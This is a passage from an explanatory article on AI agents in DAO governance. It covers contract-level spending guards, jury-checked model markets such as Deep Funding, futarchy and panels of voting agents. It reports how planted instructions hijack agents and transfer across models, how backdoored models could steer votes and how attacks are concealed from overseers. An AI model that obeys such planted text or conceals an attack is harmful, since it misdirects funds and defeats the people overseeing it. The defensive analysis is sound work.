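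The last two steps deal with what Ghosh calls state drift, changes on the blockchain between the check and execution. Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 honest.

| Defence | Harmful cases prevented | Honest cases passed | Total taken by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
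| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

Fifty of the harmful scenarios used state drift. Simulation alone missed all of them and the allowlist missed 40, but no attacker gained anything against the full system. Forty of the transactions were cancelled. In the other ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions before execution but found no profitable way to trade within them. Ghosh warns that with other pools and trade sizes, such an attacker could take up to about 1% of what the wallet was due to receive, because the post-conditions allow a shortfall of that size.

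All nine failures came from one kind of attack, a slow drain. The attacker ran an exchange pool that paid slightly less than a fair price, and the agent made 20 to 30 swaps there. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which the 3% rule allows. A separate $5,000 budget for the whole session eventually stopped the swaps, after the attacker had taken $4,530 to $4,760. Without the guard, the attacker took $5,700 to $10,800. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who could return daily might take almost $35,000 a week.

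Fees from honest transactions use up the same budget. In five sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each, 183 of the 200 went through, and in three sessions the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions. A busy treasury would need a larger budget, which would also let an attacker drain more. The checks took a fraction of a second and added about $1 to a typical transaction at moderate Ethereum fees.

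Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% rate doesn't estimate how well the guard would stop real thieves. The rate also depends heavily on the mix of attacks. The tests used 14 kinds with ten variants each, and adding a second kind of slow drain with the same results as the first would have lowered the rate to 88%. The exchange pools were simplified, the reference prices never changed, and the tests replayed no real thefts. Ghosh asks for attacks written by people who have never seen the guard, and an audit of the guard's first draft shows why they are needed. The draft recorded a payment at the amount the agent sent, even if the token's owner took most of it as a fee on the way. After the audit, Ghosh added a check on what the payee receives. Without it, attackers would have collected 30–90% of each payment in ten further scenarios.

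Elem and Talmon describe a related network-wide safeguard. On Linea, protocols can register conditions that should never occur. The operator that orders transactions simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce such a condition. Members have to trust the operator to apply the rules.

### Where the limits fail

Contract limits enforce only the rules someone wrote into them. Ghosh writes that "a correct proof of a weak policy is still weak." Aave provides a second example, in which the rule was in an agent's specification but not in the contract. In February 2026, according to LlamaRisk, one of Aave's automated interest-rate agents lowered a rate under stress when its specification called for raising it, and the rate stayed below its stated minimum for more than 125 hours. A minimum in the contract would have blocked those updates. LlamaRisk recommends that before approving any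 agent, the DAO publish an analysis of what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its bounds permit. For a treasury agent, the analysis would assume that it pays the full cap every week to the worst recipient on the list.

Proof-Gated Signing would allow such payments. Its formula subtracts payments to listed payees before it calculates the loss, so paying $20,000 to a listed contractor counts as no loss and uses none of the $5,000 budget. The checks would pass even if the contractor had done no work, or had planted the instruction that made the agent pay her. The only limit on the amount is the cap for that payee. A DAO can release the money in stages, but somebody still has to judge whether she has completed each one. This is the main danger in a grants programme, because an undeserving applicant who gets a good score can be paid without breaking any rule about where money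 may go.

A veto only works if somebody uses it, because a queued payment goes ahead unless someone objects. Most DAO members rarely vote, so they are unlikely to catch a bad payment. If the committee in the earlier example stops reading the queue, the expected loss from a hijack rises from $40,000 back to $200,000, and it keeps growing if nobody reviews past payments either. An attacker can add to the committee's work by splitting $50,000 into a hundred payments of $500, each too small to seem worth checking.

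Making someone responsible for monitoring the protocol helps, provided they have the power to act in time. LlamaRisk noticed Aave's wrongful liquidations within minutes, but it had no right to review the update beforehand and could not inspect the agent's code. The proposal for manual changes would give LlamaRisk a day to cancel each change on its own authority. Changes by automated agents would still have no delay, at least at first, so they would get less scrutiny than manual ones.

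A DAO can test its veto by occasionally queuing a bad payment to an address it controls and recording how often the committee cancels it. Without such tests, any estimate of the share of bad payments the committee catches, such as 80%, is a guess. For large payments, the DAO can also require the committee's signature before the money moves, so that a fraudulent grant isn't released just because the committee overlooked it. Honest grants may then be delayed when the committee is inattentive.

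## Can a market of models checked by a human jury allocate funds?

Contract limits can stop an agent from overpaying a contractor, but somebody still has to judge whether her work deserves the money. In his September 2025 post, Buterin proposed giving that job to a market of models instead of a single AI. Anyone may submit a model, anyone may trigger a spot-check of a decision, and a human jury rules on the decisions that are checked. Models earn money by matching the jury's rulings, so their owners and outside speculators both have a reason to look for manipulation.

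### Predicting an expensive judgement

The proposal builds on Buterin's (2024) essay, *Vitalik: From Prediction Markets to Information Finance*. In info finance, you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then design a market to reveal it (quoted in English in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, 2024). Election markets do this for a future event. Buterin, following the economist Robin Hanson, suggested doing the same for human judgement.

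Suppose a DAO trusts a panel of experts but can't afford to convene it for every grant. For each grant, it opens a market on what the panel would decide. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the panel never meets, and the DAO acts on the market's prediction. In the remaining case, picked at random or because the trading was heavy, the panel meets, and traders who predicted its verdict profit at the expense of those who didn't. Since nobody knows which market the panel will check, traders have a reason to predict honestly in all of them.

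Few people would study a grant application to win a few dollars, but Buterin expects AI traders to do so. He thinks even a market with $10 of trading could then produce a fairly good answer. He calls the market the engine and the trusted human process the steering wheel.

### How Deep Funding turns comparisons into money

Deep Funding, an experiment that Buterin inspired and helped fund, applies this idea to open-source software. Ethereum relies on projects such as Solidity, the language of most of its smart contracts, and those projects rely on other people's code. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta draw this as a graph, with Ethereum at the top, its main code repositories below it, and their dependencies below them. Each link has a weight, its share of the credit. The weights under Ethereum add up to 1, as do the weights under each repository. An originality score sets how much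 money a repository keeps before passing the rest to its dependencies.

The operators' status update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, gives an example from a $350,000 round. A repository with a weight of 0.1 receives $35,000. If its originality score is 80%, it keeps $28,000, and its dependencies share the remaining $7,000.

Jurors compare two projects at a time rather than setting these weights directly. They say which project has been more valuable to Ethereum, and by how many times. Buterin prefers such narrow questions because people are bad at abstract ones. His example, reported by Coinlive, is of people who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and the same to save 200,000.

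The models propose weights for every project, and the contest scores them against the jurors' comparisons. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, describes the 2025 scoring rule, which can be written as

error = (1/n) Σ [ln(w_A / w_B) − ln m]²

Here w_A and w_B are the model's weights for two projects, *m* is how many times more valuable the juror considered A, and *n* is the number of comparisons. The model with the lowest error wins. Because of the logarithms, rating a project at twice its value is penalized as much as rating it at half.

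Suppose jurors say that A is worth twice as much as B, B three times as much as C, and A four times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth six times as much as C, which conflicts with the third, so no model can match all three answers and score zero. One model in the table followed an instruction planted in C's documentation.

| Model | Weights for A, B, C | Error on A–B | Error on B–C | Error on A–C | Mean error |
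|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Best possible fit | 56%, 32%, 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fooled model | 30%, 15%, 55% | 0 | 5.75 | 3.97 | 3.24 |

The fooled model would give C $55,000 of a $100,000 pool instead of $10,000, but its error is about 60 times the sensible model's, so it would lose the contest. But it would have scored perfectly if the jurors had compared only A and B. In a round with 98 projects, ten random comparisons have only a 19% chance of including a given project, while two hundred have a 98% chance.

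Later rounds changed the rule. GG24, the 24th grants round of the funding organisation Gitcoin, first combines the jurors' comparisons into one set of weights. According to a participant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a model's score is the sum of its absolute differences from those weights. The combining step uses Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size, so a single extreme answer has less influence.

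### Why planted text should earn less

When an applicant deceives an AI treasurer, its operator may suffer no loss. In Deep Funding, a model misled by planted text tends to lose to one that ignored it, so its owner has a reason to filter such text out of its inputs.

The owner can also decide what the model reads. The model that duemelin describes used only the jurors' comparisons, so projects could not inject instructions into it. Aura, a GG24 entry, relied on measures such as a repository's age, size and number of stars (GitHub's version of a "like"). A project can inflate these measures but can't put instructions in them. Other entrants let language models read descriptions of the projects, and the contest tests whether the extra information is worth the risk.

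Yeung and colleagues also turned the contest into a market, partly because a contest rewards people for submitting many models in the hope that one scores well by chance. In a market, every prediction costs money. Suppose a project wants to keep all its funding and buys "UP" tokens until their price implies 100% originality. If the jury decides on 80%, each UP token pays 80 cents, so the project loses 20 cents on every token it bought for a dollar, and whoever took the other side makes a profit.

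These incentives work only if the checks are unpredictable. Yeung and colleagues compare traders to students who have to revise every topic because any of them might come up in the exam. The 2025 contest showed the problem with predictable checks. After the organisers had released the test data, one team reached the top of the leaderboard with a simple model that it knew was overfitted (tuned too closely to answers it had already seen). Another entrant's model was in the provisional top ten but earned nothing on the final, hidden comparisons.

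Jurors also need to see the evidence that the models used. If download records show that a project has exaggerated its popularity, but jurors see only the project's claim, a model that checked the records loses to one that relied on the claim. The reward for being right has to cover the cost of checking such claims.

### What the rounds paid and found

Deep Funding promised $170,000 to repositories and $50,000 for winning models and shared tools in its first contest, in 2025 (*Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*). The operators date the trial run to late 2025. It received 30 entries, and the winning model's weights determined how money was divided among 45 repositories.

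A prediction market ran alongside the trial, and traders bet more than $10,000. The operators gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three made a small loss. The operators also supplied about $44,000 so that traders always had someone to trade against, and got back about $38,000. The $6,000 difference, or roughly $130 per repository, is what they paid for the market's information.

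GG24 put $350,000 into Deep Funding. The winning model from the trial chose 80 of 201 new candidates, and the operators removed 27 that were inactive or apps instead of infrastructure. They added the 44 repositories from the trial and one of their own, for a total of 98. At the time of their update, they had about 500 judgements from 50 people, and model builders had placed $1,500 in trades. Final payments had not been settled because the round was due to end after the next one, GG25.

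Gitcoin tested prediction separately in its 23rd round by asking entrants to forecast how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that the best of 11 models had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for a model with no useful information. So models can predict how people will allocate money, but this result doesn't show whether the allocation was good.

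The juries have been the weaker part of the experiment. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examines 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of dependencies, they chose the same winner 89% of the time. For Ethereum's main projects, which are closer in importance, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 63% figure comes from 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 74%. Jurors who thought for longer didn't give noticeably better answers.

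Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. Niemerg found in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the typical juror, comparing two projects, called one five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a programming tool. Once combined with the other data, that answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and the juror had no way to see this.

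This noise weakens the defence against injection. Even duemelin's weights, fitted directly to 374 of the jurors' comparisons, had a mean squared error of 4.22, equivalent to missing a juror's ratio by a factor of about eight. If a planted text multiplies a project's weight relative to the others by *f*, and jurors' errors are independent with variance σ², the fooled model's worse score stands out clearly (by two standard deviations) after about

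16σ² / (ln f)²

comparisons that include the project. With σ² at 4.22, that means 12 comparisons for the elevenfold exaggeration in the earlier example, but 140 for a text that merely doubles the weight. GG24 had collected about 200 comparisons of its main repositories, so each of the 98 appeared in about four.

A fooled model still scores worse on average, so an owner who enters many rounds gains by cleaning the model's inputs, even if no single round exposes the problem. But the DAO pays out after each round, and a modest manipulation would probably go unnoticed.

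### Bribed jurors

An applicant who can't fool the models might try to bribe the jury. Random checks make this harder because he doesn't know which comparison the jury will check. But Buterin's design also lets anyone trigger a check, so an applicant could bribe a juror first and then request a check of his own project. A DAO can prevent this by drawing the jurors at random after the request.

Keeping jurors' identities secret also helps. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding them during trading, mainly so that traders predict a project's value and not the known tastes of particular jurors. Gasquez, who has competed in both the contest and the market, argues in *Deep Funding* for public jurors because they would have reputations to protect. A DAO could get much of both benefits by publishing the jurors' names and judgements after the money is paid.

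In GG24, anyone with an ENS name can be a juror, so an applicant could submit judgements under several names. A committee of three therefore decides which judgements count. Two members are from the Dev Tools Guild, a group with repositories in the round, and the third is a round operator. The operators call the committee a stopgap and acknowledge that it has significant power. The committee admits new members by majority vote. If it accepts judgements the same way, an applicant would need to persuade only two people.

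The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of jurors. According to Gasquez, the pilot's Huber loss gave about 30% of the weight to the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals, more than jurors thought reasonable. Duemelin's squared-error fit gave it 17% on a similar set of comparisons. In a $350,000 round, the difference is about $45,000.

### Jurors who rely on AI

Jurors may ask a chatbot for the answer, as some ICML reviewers did after promising not to. Verdict, the app Niemerg built for GG24's jurors, gives them all AI help. It summarizes each project and recommends which one to choose and by what multiple. The summaries were the jurors' favorite feature, since few of them knew all 98 projects.

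The app wrote each summary from a research report by another model and from the project's README, an introductory page that the project writes itself. An instruction planted in a README could therefore reach both the jury and the competing models. If it misled both in the same way, the jury would reward the fooled models.

The recommendations are also less independent than they look. Niemerg based them on weights calculated by Gasquez, and told the model to disagree with those weights less than 10% of the time. A juror who simply accepts the recommendation mostly scores the contest against one entrant's opinion. Niemerg meant the recommendations as a reference point that jurors could reject, and they might correct the habit of exaggerating. The operators could measure their influence by hiding them from half the jurors and comparing the two groups' answers.

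The maintainers of each repository see a table of its dependencies already filled in with AI weights and correct the entries they disagree with. Niemerg reports that they typically changed four to seven of about 70 entries. This saves them a great deal of work, and several said the AI had found the most important dependencies. But one entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* used the same AI weights as an input, so any agreement between that model and the maintainers may be partly because both started from the same numbers.

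A text that fools every model in a contest doesn't change their ranking much, so no owner is punished for it. A market handles this better because a single trader who notices the problem can bet against all the others. She makes money only if the jury sees it too, which is a good reason to show jurors the original documents and require a written explanation.

### When the trader is also an applicant

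The operators argue that attempts to inflate a project's price strengthen the market by giving other traders easy profits. Gitcoin makes the same argument about projects that bribe their communities for support. The argument works well for someone who only wants to make money by trading. But an applicant also receives funding according to the price, so it can treat trading losses as a cost of getting that funding.

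In GG24, raising a project's weight from 1% to 3% would bring it another $7,000. Suppose its owner buys tokens at an average of 2 cents each and the jury later values them at 1 cent. She loses 1 cent per token, so she profits if she can hold the price at 3% by buying fewer than 700,000 tokens, which would cost $14,000. She would probably wait until just before the close, when others have little time to respond. Gasquez warns of this kind of last-minute gaming.

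Trades in GG24 totaled only $1,500 when the operators published their update. An applicant who spent that much and lost all of it would still profit if her weight rose by half a percentage point, which is worth $1,750. How far $1,500 would move the price depends on how much money the operators have supplied for trading. The operators haven't found a good amount, because prices barely move from their starting values when there is too much and swing wildly when there is too little.

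The starting values matter a great deal when few people trade. In GG24 they came from the model that won the trial, so without enough trading the market mostly pays out according to one model. This is safer than having an AI treasurer read new applications, because the model's weights come from an earlier contest and people can override them, but it isn't the competition Buterin described.

The rules let the operator replace market prices with its own judgement when manipulation is suspected. Yeung and colleagues would also let anyone pay for a jury to evaluate a suspicious weight. Both measures could stop a crude attempt, but letting the operator overrule the market means having to trust the operator too. It would be simpler to base payments on average prices over several weeks, so that an applicant would have to hold the price up for longer. A DAO could also ban applicants from trading,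 but they could still trade through anonymous wallets.

Rare checks make it harder to attract honest traders. If a DAO checks one market in 10,000 and returns the stakes in the others, a trader who would make $1,000 from a check expects to make only 10 cents. Yeung and colleagues reduce how much money traders need by letting one dollar back predictions in many markets at once. For example, a dollar buys a token in each of 100 markets, and if the jury checks two of them, those two share the whole payout. A trader can then bet on 100 projects with $1 instead of $100, but her expected profit must still be large enough to make studying all of them worthwhile.

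### What counts as the right answer?

Deep Funding's jurors judge whether one project has been more valuable than another to Ethereum's success. Reasonable people disagree about what that means, so the jurors' answers can't be verified like the result that settles an election market. Models learn the jurors' taste, whatever it is. Aura's builder ranked projects by how much other software depends on them and found that the ranking correlated slightly negatively (−0.13) with the jury's weights. Jurors favoured Ethereum's technical specifications and the programs that run Ethereum, though little other code depends on either. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, another entrant kept improving a score by concentrating the weights on fewer projects, until Solidity alone had 37% of the weight.

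Gasquez asks why the organisers don't pay projects according to the jury's comparisons instead of using a market. This is a strong objection for the 98 repositories, since the jury has already compared many of them. It is weaker for dependencies, because the round had only about 240 human judgements of the 5,314 meaningful links that Niemerg's software identified between repositories and the code they use. Some other method has to estimate the rest, and a market at least gives people a reason to correct those estimates.

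More judgements would help, but they are hard to get. About 50 people logged in to Verdict and roughly 20 finished, even though Buterin had publicised it. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best came from one-on-one sessions with maintainers. Niemerg proposes requiring every funded project to supply a juror. This would bring in people who know the software, but it would also fill the jury with applicants, so jurors would have to skip comparisons that involve their own projects or close rivals.

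Buterin also has reservations about Deep Funding. Live Bitcoin News reports that he praised it for rewarding merit and keeping people in control of the AI, but thought it suited a "stable era" in which many people agree to put money into a single mechanism.

### Futarchy

Futarchy, which Hanson proposed, needs no jury because it uses market prices to predict a decision's consequences. A DAO first chooses a measure of success, usually the price of its own token. For each proposal it opens two markets, one for the token's price if the proposal passes and one for its price if it fails. If the token trades at $10.30 in the first and $10.00 in the second, the proposal passes. The DAO then cancels the trades in the second market, since the proposal didn't fail.

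MetaDAO is the best-known example. Its steady income is evidence of demand for this way of making decisions, but little evidence of how well it resists manipulation. MetaDAO compares average prices over the trading period, so a trader can't win simply by moving the price in the final minutes.

Futarchy judges decisions by the token's price, a much clearer test of success than Deep Funding has. It has no jurors to bribe or mislead with planted text, and a trader whose model relies on a false claim loses money when the token turns out to be worth less than the model predicted. But the method works only for decisions large enough to affect the token's price. A $50,000 grant is 0.04% of Arbitrum's $125 million treasury, and a crypto token's price moves far more than that on an ordinary day, so traders would have almost no basis for estimating the grant's effect.

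Small grants would also be the cheapest to manipulate relative to the reward. Suppose an applicant for a $50,000 grant has to buy $500,000 of tokens in the "pass" market at 2% above their real value. If the proposal passes, she has overpaid by $10,000 and receives $50,000. She loses money only if other traders sell her more than $2.5 million of tokens at that price, and they are unlikely to commit that much over one small grant. Futarchy therefore suits a few large decisions, such as whether to merge with another protocol, while a jury-checked market suits hundreds of small ones better, if the DAO can find enough jurors and traders.

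## Does it help to spread the decision over many AI agents?

A jury-checked market needs jurors and traders, and both are hard to find. In February 2026 Buterin proposed a different use of AI in DAOs, giving each member a model that votes only for that member. An attacker who deceives one agent then gains only one member's votes. Similarly, if a panel of different models must agree before money moves, deceiving one of them isn't enough. Both protections depend on whether a text that deceives one agent also deceives the others.

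### A model for each member

Buterin had described the problem a month earlier. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026), he blamed a lack of privacy, which turns governance into a "social game", and decision fatigue. Members who have to vote every week start out eager but lose interest after a month.

*Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a remedy in which each DAO member trains a personal voting agent on their past messages and stated values. The agent votes on routine matters and asks the member only about important ones. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) had already proposed a similar model of representation.

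The proposal is compatible with Buterin's September 2025 warning, in which he objected to an AI that allocates everybody's money. A personal agent serves one voter, and other voters can outvote it. In the same February post, quoted in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he called "AI becomes the government" dystopian. In the terms of his 2024 essay, each agent is a player in the game rather than part of its rules. That distinction weakens if agents cast most of the votes and all react the same way to a given text.

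Spreading the decision over many agents also helps less when a few members hold most of the tokens. If 1% of holders control 90% of the votes, which Shreves reports is common, an attacker needs to capture only a few large holders' agents.

### What the privacy technology protects

Buterin wants to keep the votes secret. A zero-knowledge proof would let a member show that they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet or their choice. Secrecy would make bribery harder, because the buyer couldn't check how the seller voted. It would also prevent small holders from copying large ones.

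An agent may also need private information, such as a job application or the evidence in a legal dispute. Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers, which calculate a result together without any one of them having all of it. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that hides data from the computer's owner and can certify which program it ran.

None of this stops prompt injection, and neither does a proof that the right model ran. Sealed environments on chips aren't fully reliable either. Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) says they "get broken all the time". Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would give stronger privacy. But it takes so much computation that anyone with enough computing power to run a model that way could run the same model at home.

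Buterin mostly uses an open-weight model on his own laptop. This keeps his data private, but the model can't do his harder programming tasks. A DAO whose members did the same would probably be easier to attack, because open-weight models are less resistant to injection. Buterin also worries about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model's creator trains into it and can trigger later. If thousands of members used the same backdoored model, its creator could put the trigger in a proposal and steer all their votes.

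### Blockchains whose validators run language models

GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses panels of AI models to settle questions that ordinary smart contracts can't, such as whether a piece of work meets its description. On most blockchains, the computers that check transactions, called validators, must all get exactly the same result, but language models rarely do. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* explains that one validator, the leader, proposes a result and the others independently check whether it is acceptable. According to GenLayer, each validator runs an AI model, such as GPT, LLaMA or Claude.

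GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* describes several defences against prompt injection. At least three of five randomly drawn validators must confirm a transaction, and anyone with an interest in the result can post a bond to appeal to a panel about twice the size. Validators can also paraphrase or filter the input before their models read it, each in a different way. The article advises developers to avoid feeding users' text to the models where possible, which would be hard for a grants programme that needs its models to read applications. It gives no test results for any of these defences.

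If an injection captures each validator independently 20% of the time, it captures at least three of five in 5.8% of cases and at least six of ten in 0.6%. But if it always works on one popular model and never on the others, and 40% of validators run that model, the attacker wins the first panel of five 32% of the time and an appeal panel of ten 17% of the time. Random selection stops the attacker from knowing who will judge his transaction, but he can submit another and may get a panel with more vulnerable validators.

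GenLayer's payments may also discourage validators from running different models. Maheswaran reports in *Genlayer Bradbury Testnet* that the network rewards validators who side with the majority and penalises those who don't. An operator therefore has a reason to run whichever model most others run. If an injection fools the majority, an operator whose model recognised it could lose money for disagreeing. Deep Funding avoids this problem by rewarding models for agreeing with a human jury instead of with one another.

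### The arithmetic of 101 agents

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Suppose 101 members have one vote each and all use agents, and a planted text has a 20% chance of capturing any given agent. If the agents fail independently, the chance that the text captures at least 51 of them is

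Σ C(101, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

or about eight in a trillion. If all the members use the same model and a text that works on one agent works on them all, the chance is 20%. The table also shows cases in between, where the members divide evenly among several models that fail independently, but each model's agents all fail together.

| Models in use | Chance of a hijacked majority |
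|---|---|
| Every agent fails independently | 0.0000000008% |
| Seven | 3.3% |
| Five | 5.8% |
| Three | 10.4% |
| One | 20% |

These figures depend on even shares. If 51 members use the same model, the chance is at least 20% whatever the other 50 use.

Agents that share a model don't always fail together, because the same text can work on one run and fail on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same models, many failed, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. A majority vote among many agents pushes the attacker's odds toward 0% or 100%. With 101 independent runs, a text that works 60% of the time on a model wins the vote about 98% of the time, while one that works 40% of the time wins only about 2% of the time. The attacker therefore needs a text that works more than half the time, and can search for one on their own copy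 of the model.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong 51 times, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli measured the number of truly independent votes with the formula

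n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and 101 would be worth only 2.5. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the whole panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Human annotators were more independent, with an equivalent figure of 4.0 to 5.8.

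The difference is also large in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

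### Do injections transfer between models?

Those studies involved ordinary mistakes, and models that make the same factual mistakes could still be vulnerable to different planted text. Tests of actual attacks show that some injections that work on one model also tend to work on others, especially those that succeed against the most resistant models.

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Participants could adapt a successful attack for use on another model, which may have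 made attacks look more transferable than they are.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on copies of six popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks that beat GPT-5, the most resistant of six models, worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant. An attacker who doesn't know which models a DAO's members use should therefore practise on the most resistant one.

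The study's figures also show how a panel of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would have performed against the same 630 attacks. The results are ranges because the study gives the overlap between each pair of models but not among all three.

| Who must be fooled | If the models failed independently | With the measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Any two of the three | 11.1% | 16.0–18.6% |
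| All three | 0.8% | 8.7–10.0% |

A majority vote would have been worse than using GPT-5 alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it. A DAO should therefore add a model to a majority panel only if that model resists attacks about as well as the others. Requiring all three models to agree would have helped, but far less than if they had failed independently. It would also have let an attacker block an honest payment by fooling just one model, and 36–37% of the attacks fooled at least one. That may be acceptable for grants, where a refusal usually only causes a delay, but not for an urgent repair to a contract.

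Attacks on scores can also transfer between models. In tests of AI paper reviewers, *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that injections refined against GPT-5 raised its scores by 2.23 points, DeepSeek-Chat's by 2.72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.19. A panel that averaged the three scores would have given about 2.4 extra points, more than GPT-5 alone. But injections refined against DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points.

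*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports the most favourable results for panels. Its strongest attack worked 73.8% of the time on the weakest single judge tested, but only 19.3% on a committee of seven varied models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) also uses the weakest judge as its baseline. A DAO would more naturally compare the committee with the best single judge, Claude 3 Opus, which the attack fooled 42.9% of the time. The committee still cut the attack's success rate by more than half relative to that judge.

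Much of the improvement may depend on which models the attacker practiced on. In the same experiments, attacks developed on open models worked on the leading closed models about 35% of the time. If an attack had an independent 35% chance of fooling each of seven judges, it would fool a majority 20% of the time, almost exactly the measured result. An attacker who refined the text against the whole committee might do considerably better.

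Using panels of models to detect attacks has also had disappointing results. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that many combinations did worse than their best member, and that adding models made this more likely. One pair that did very well, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, came from the same company, so choosing models from different companies is no substitute for testing the combination.

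### One text, many readers

Planted instructions can reach every member's agent at once, but spreading the votes over time helps limit the effect of instructions added late in the debate. If agents voted at random times during Arbitrum's fourteen-day voting period, only about one in fourteen could read a forum post from the last day before voting. Staggered voting doesn't protect against instructions in the proposal itself, so the DAO would have to freeze and inspect the proposal's text before voting opened.

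Secret ballots make a successful attack harder to notice. In a public vote, people could see that every agent running a certain model had suddenly changed sides, but zero-knowledge proofs that hide individual votes also hide this pattern. The agents' own reports may not reveal the attack either. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues tested, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed it, and 8,648 attacks still succeeded.

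A DAO could watch for hijacked agents without exposing anyone's ballot by running its own test agents, with instructions written for made-up members. If a test agent told to oppose all new spending voted for a $5 million grant, the DAO would know to examine the proposal. The test agents would need to run the same models as the members' agents, and an attacker might still find text that affects only agents with certain preferences.

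### Whose preferences does the agent have?

*Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of democracy in DAOs, points out that attackers can manipulate an agent even if it is perfectly aligned with its owner. If the agent learns from its owner's past emails and chats, attackers can also manipulate it through those, because some of the text comes from strangers. A planted message that makes the owner seem to favour a certain company could affect every later vote on that company, even if the proposals contain nothing suspicious. The false memories that Patlan and colleagues planted worked in much the same way.

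An agent could learn its owner's preferences only from messages the owner wrote, and store them in a short statement that the owner approves and the agent can't edit. The statement would be easy to check but wouldn't cover every vote, so the agent would have to ask its owner more often.

In Buterin's proposal, the agent decides which matters are important enough to ask its user about, so a hijacked agent may not ask. Ordinary software should therefore trigger some alerts, such as when a proposal would spend more than 1% of the treasury or change a contract. Disagreement between two models can trigger others. In Korgul and colleagues' tests, 136 attacks fooled GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 or both. Of these, 64 (47%) fooled only one model, so an agent that consulted both would have noticed a disagreement. The other 72 fooled both models and would have triggered no alert.

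A person may be a better second check than another model. For risky wallet transactions, Buterin recommends requiring approval from both the owner and the model, with a much slower procedure for the owner to override the model. He hopes that people and models "fail in distinct ways", and the evidence that models share their errors supports choosing a person over a second model. A voting agent could work similarly by abstaining on any flagged proposal until its owner confirms the vote. On Arbitrum, abstentions count towards the quorum, so agents that abstain would not prevent a proposal from reaching it.

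This requires owners to answer. A delay between the agents' votes and the final count, like Event Horizon's, gives owners time to correct a vote. It won't help members who set up an agent so they could stop thinking about governance.

In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, BeTrueCore argues for returning the vote to people and giving AI only read access. Members would vote in secret, with running totals hidden until voting closed. A captured model could then slant what people read but couldn't cast their votes. But few people may vote, as Event Horizon found before it switched to agents. Those who do may also take advice from the same chatbot, and the DAO would then have no agents to test or logs to inspect after an attack.
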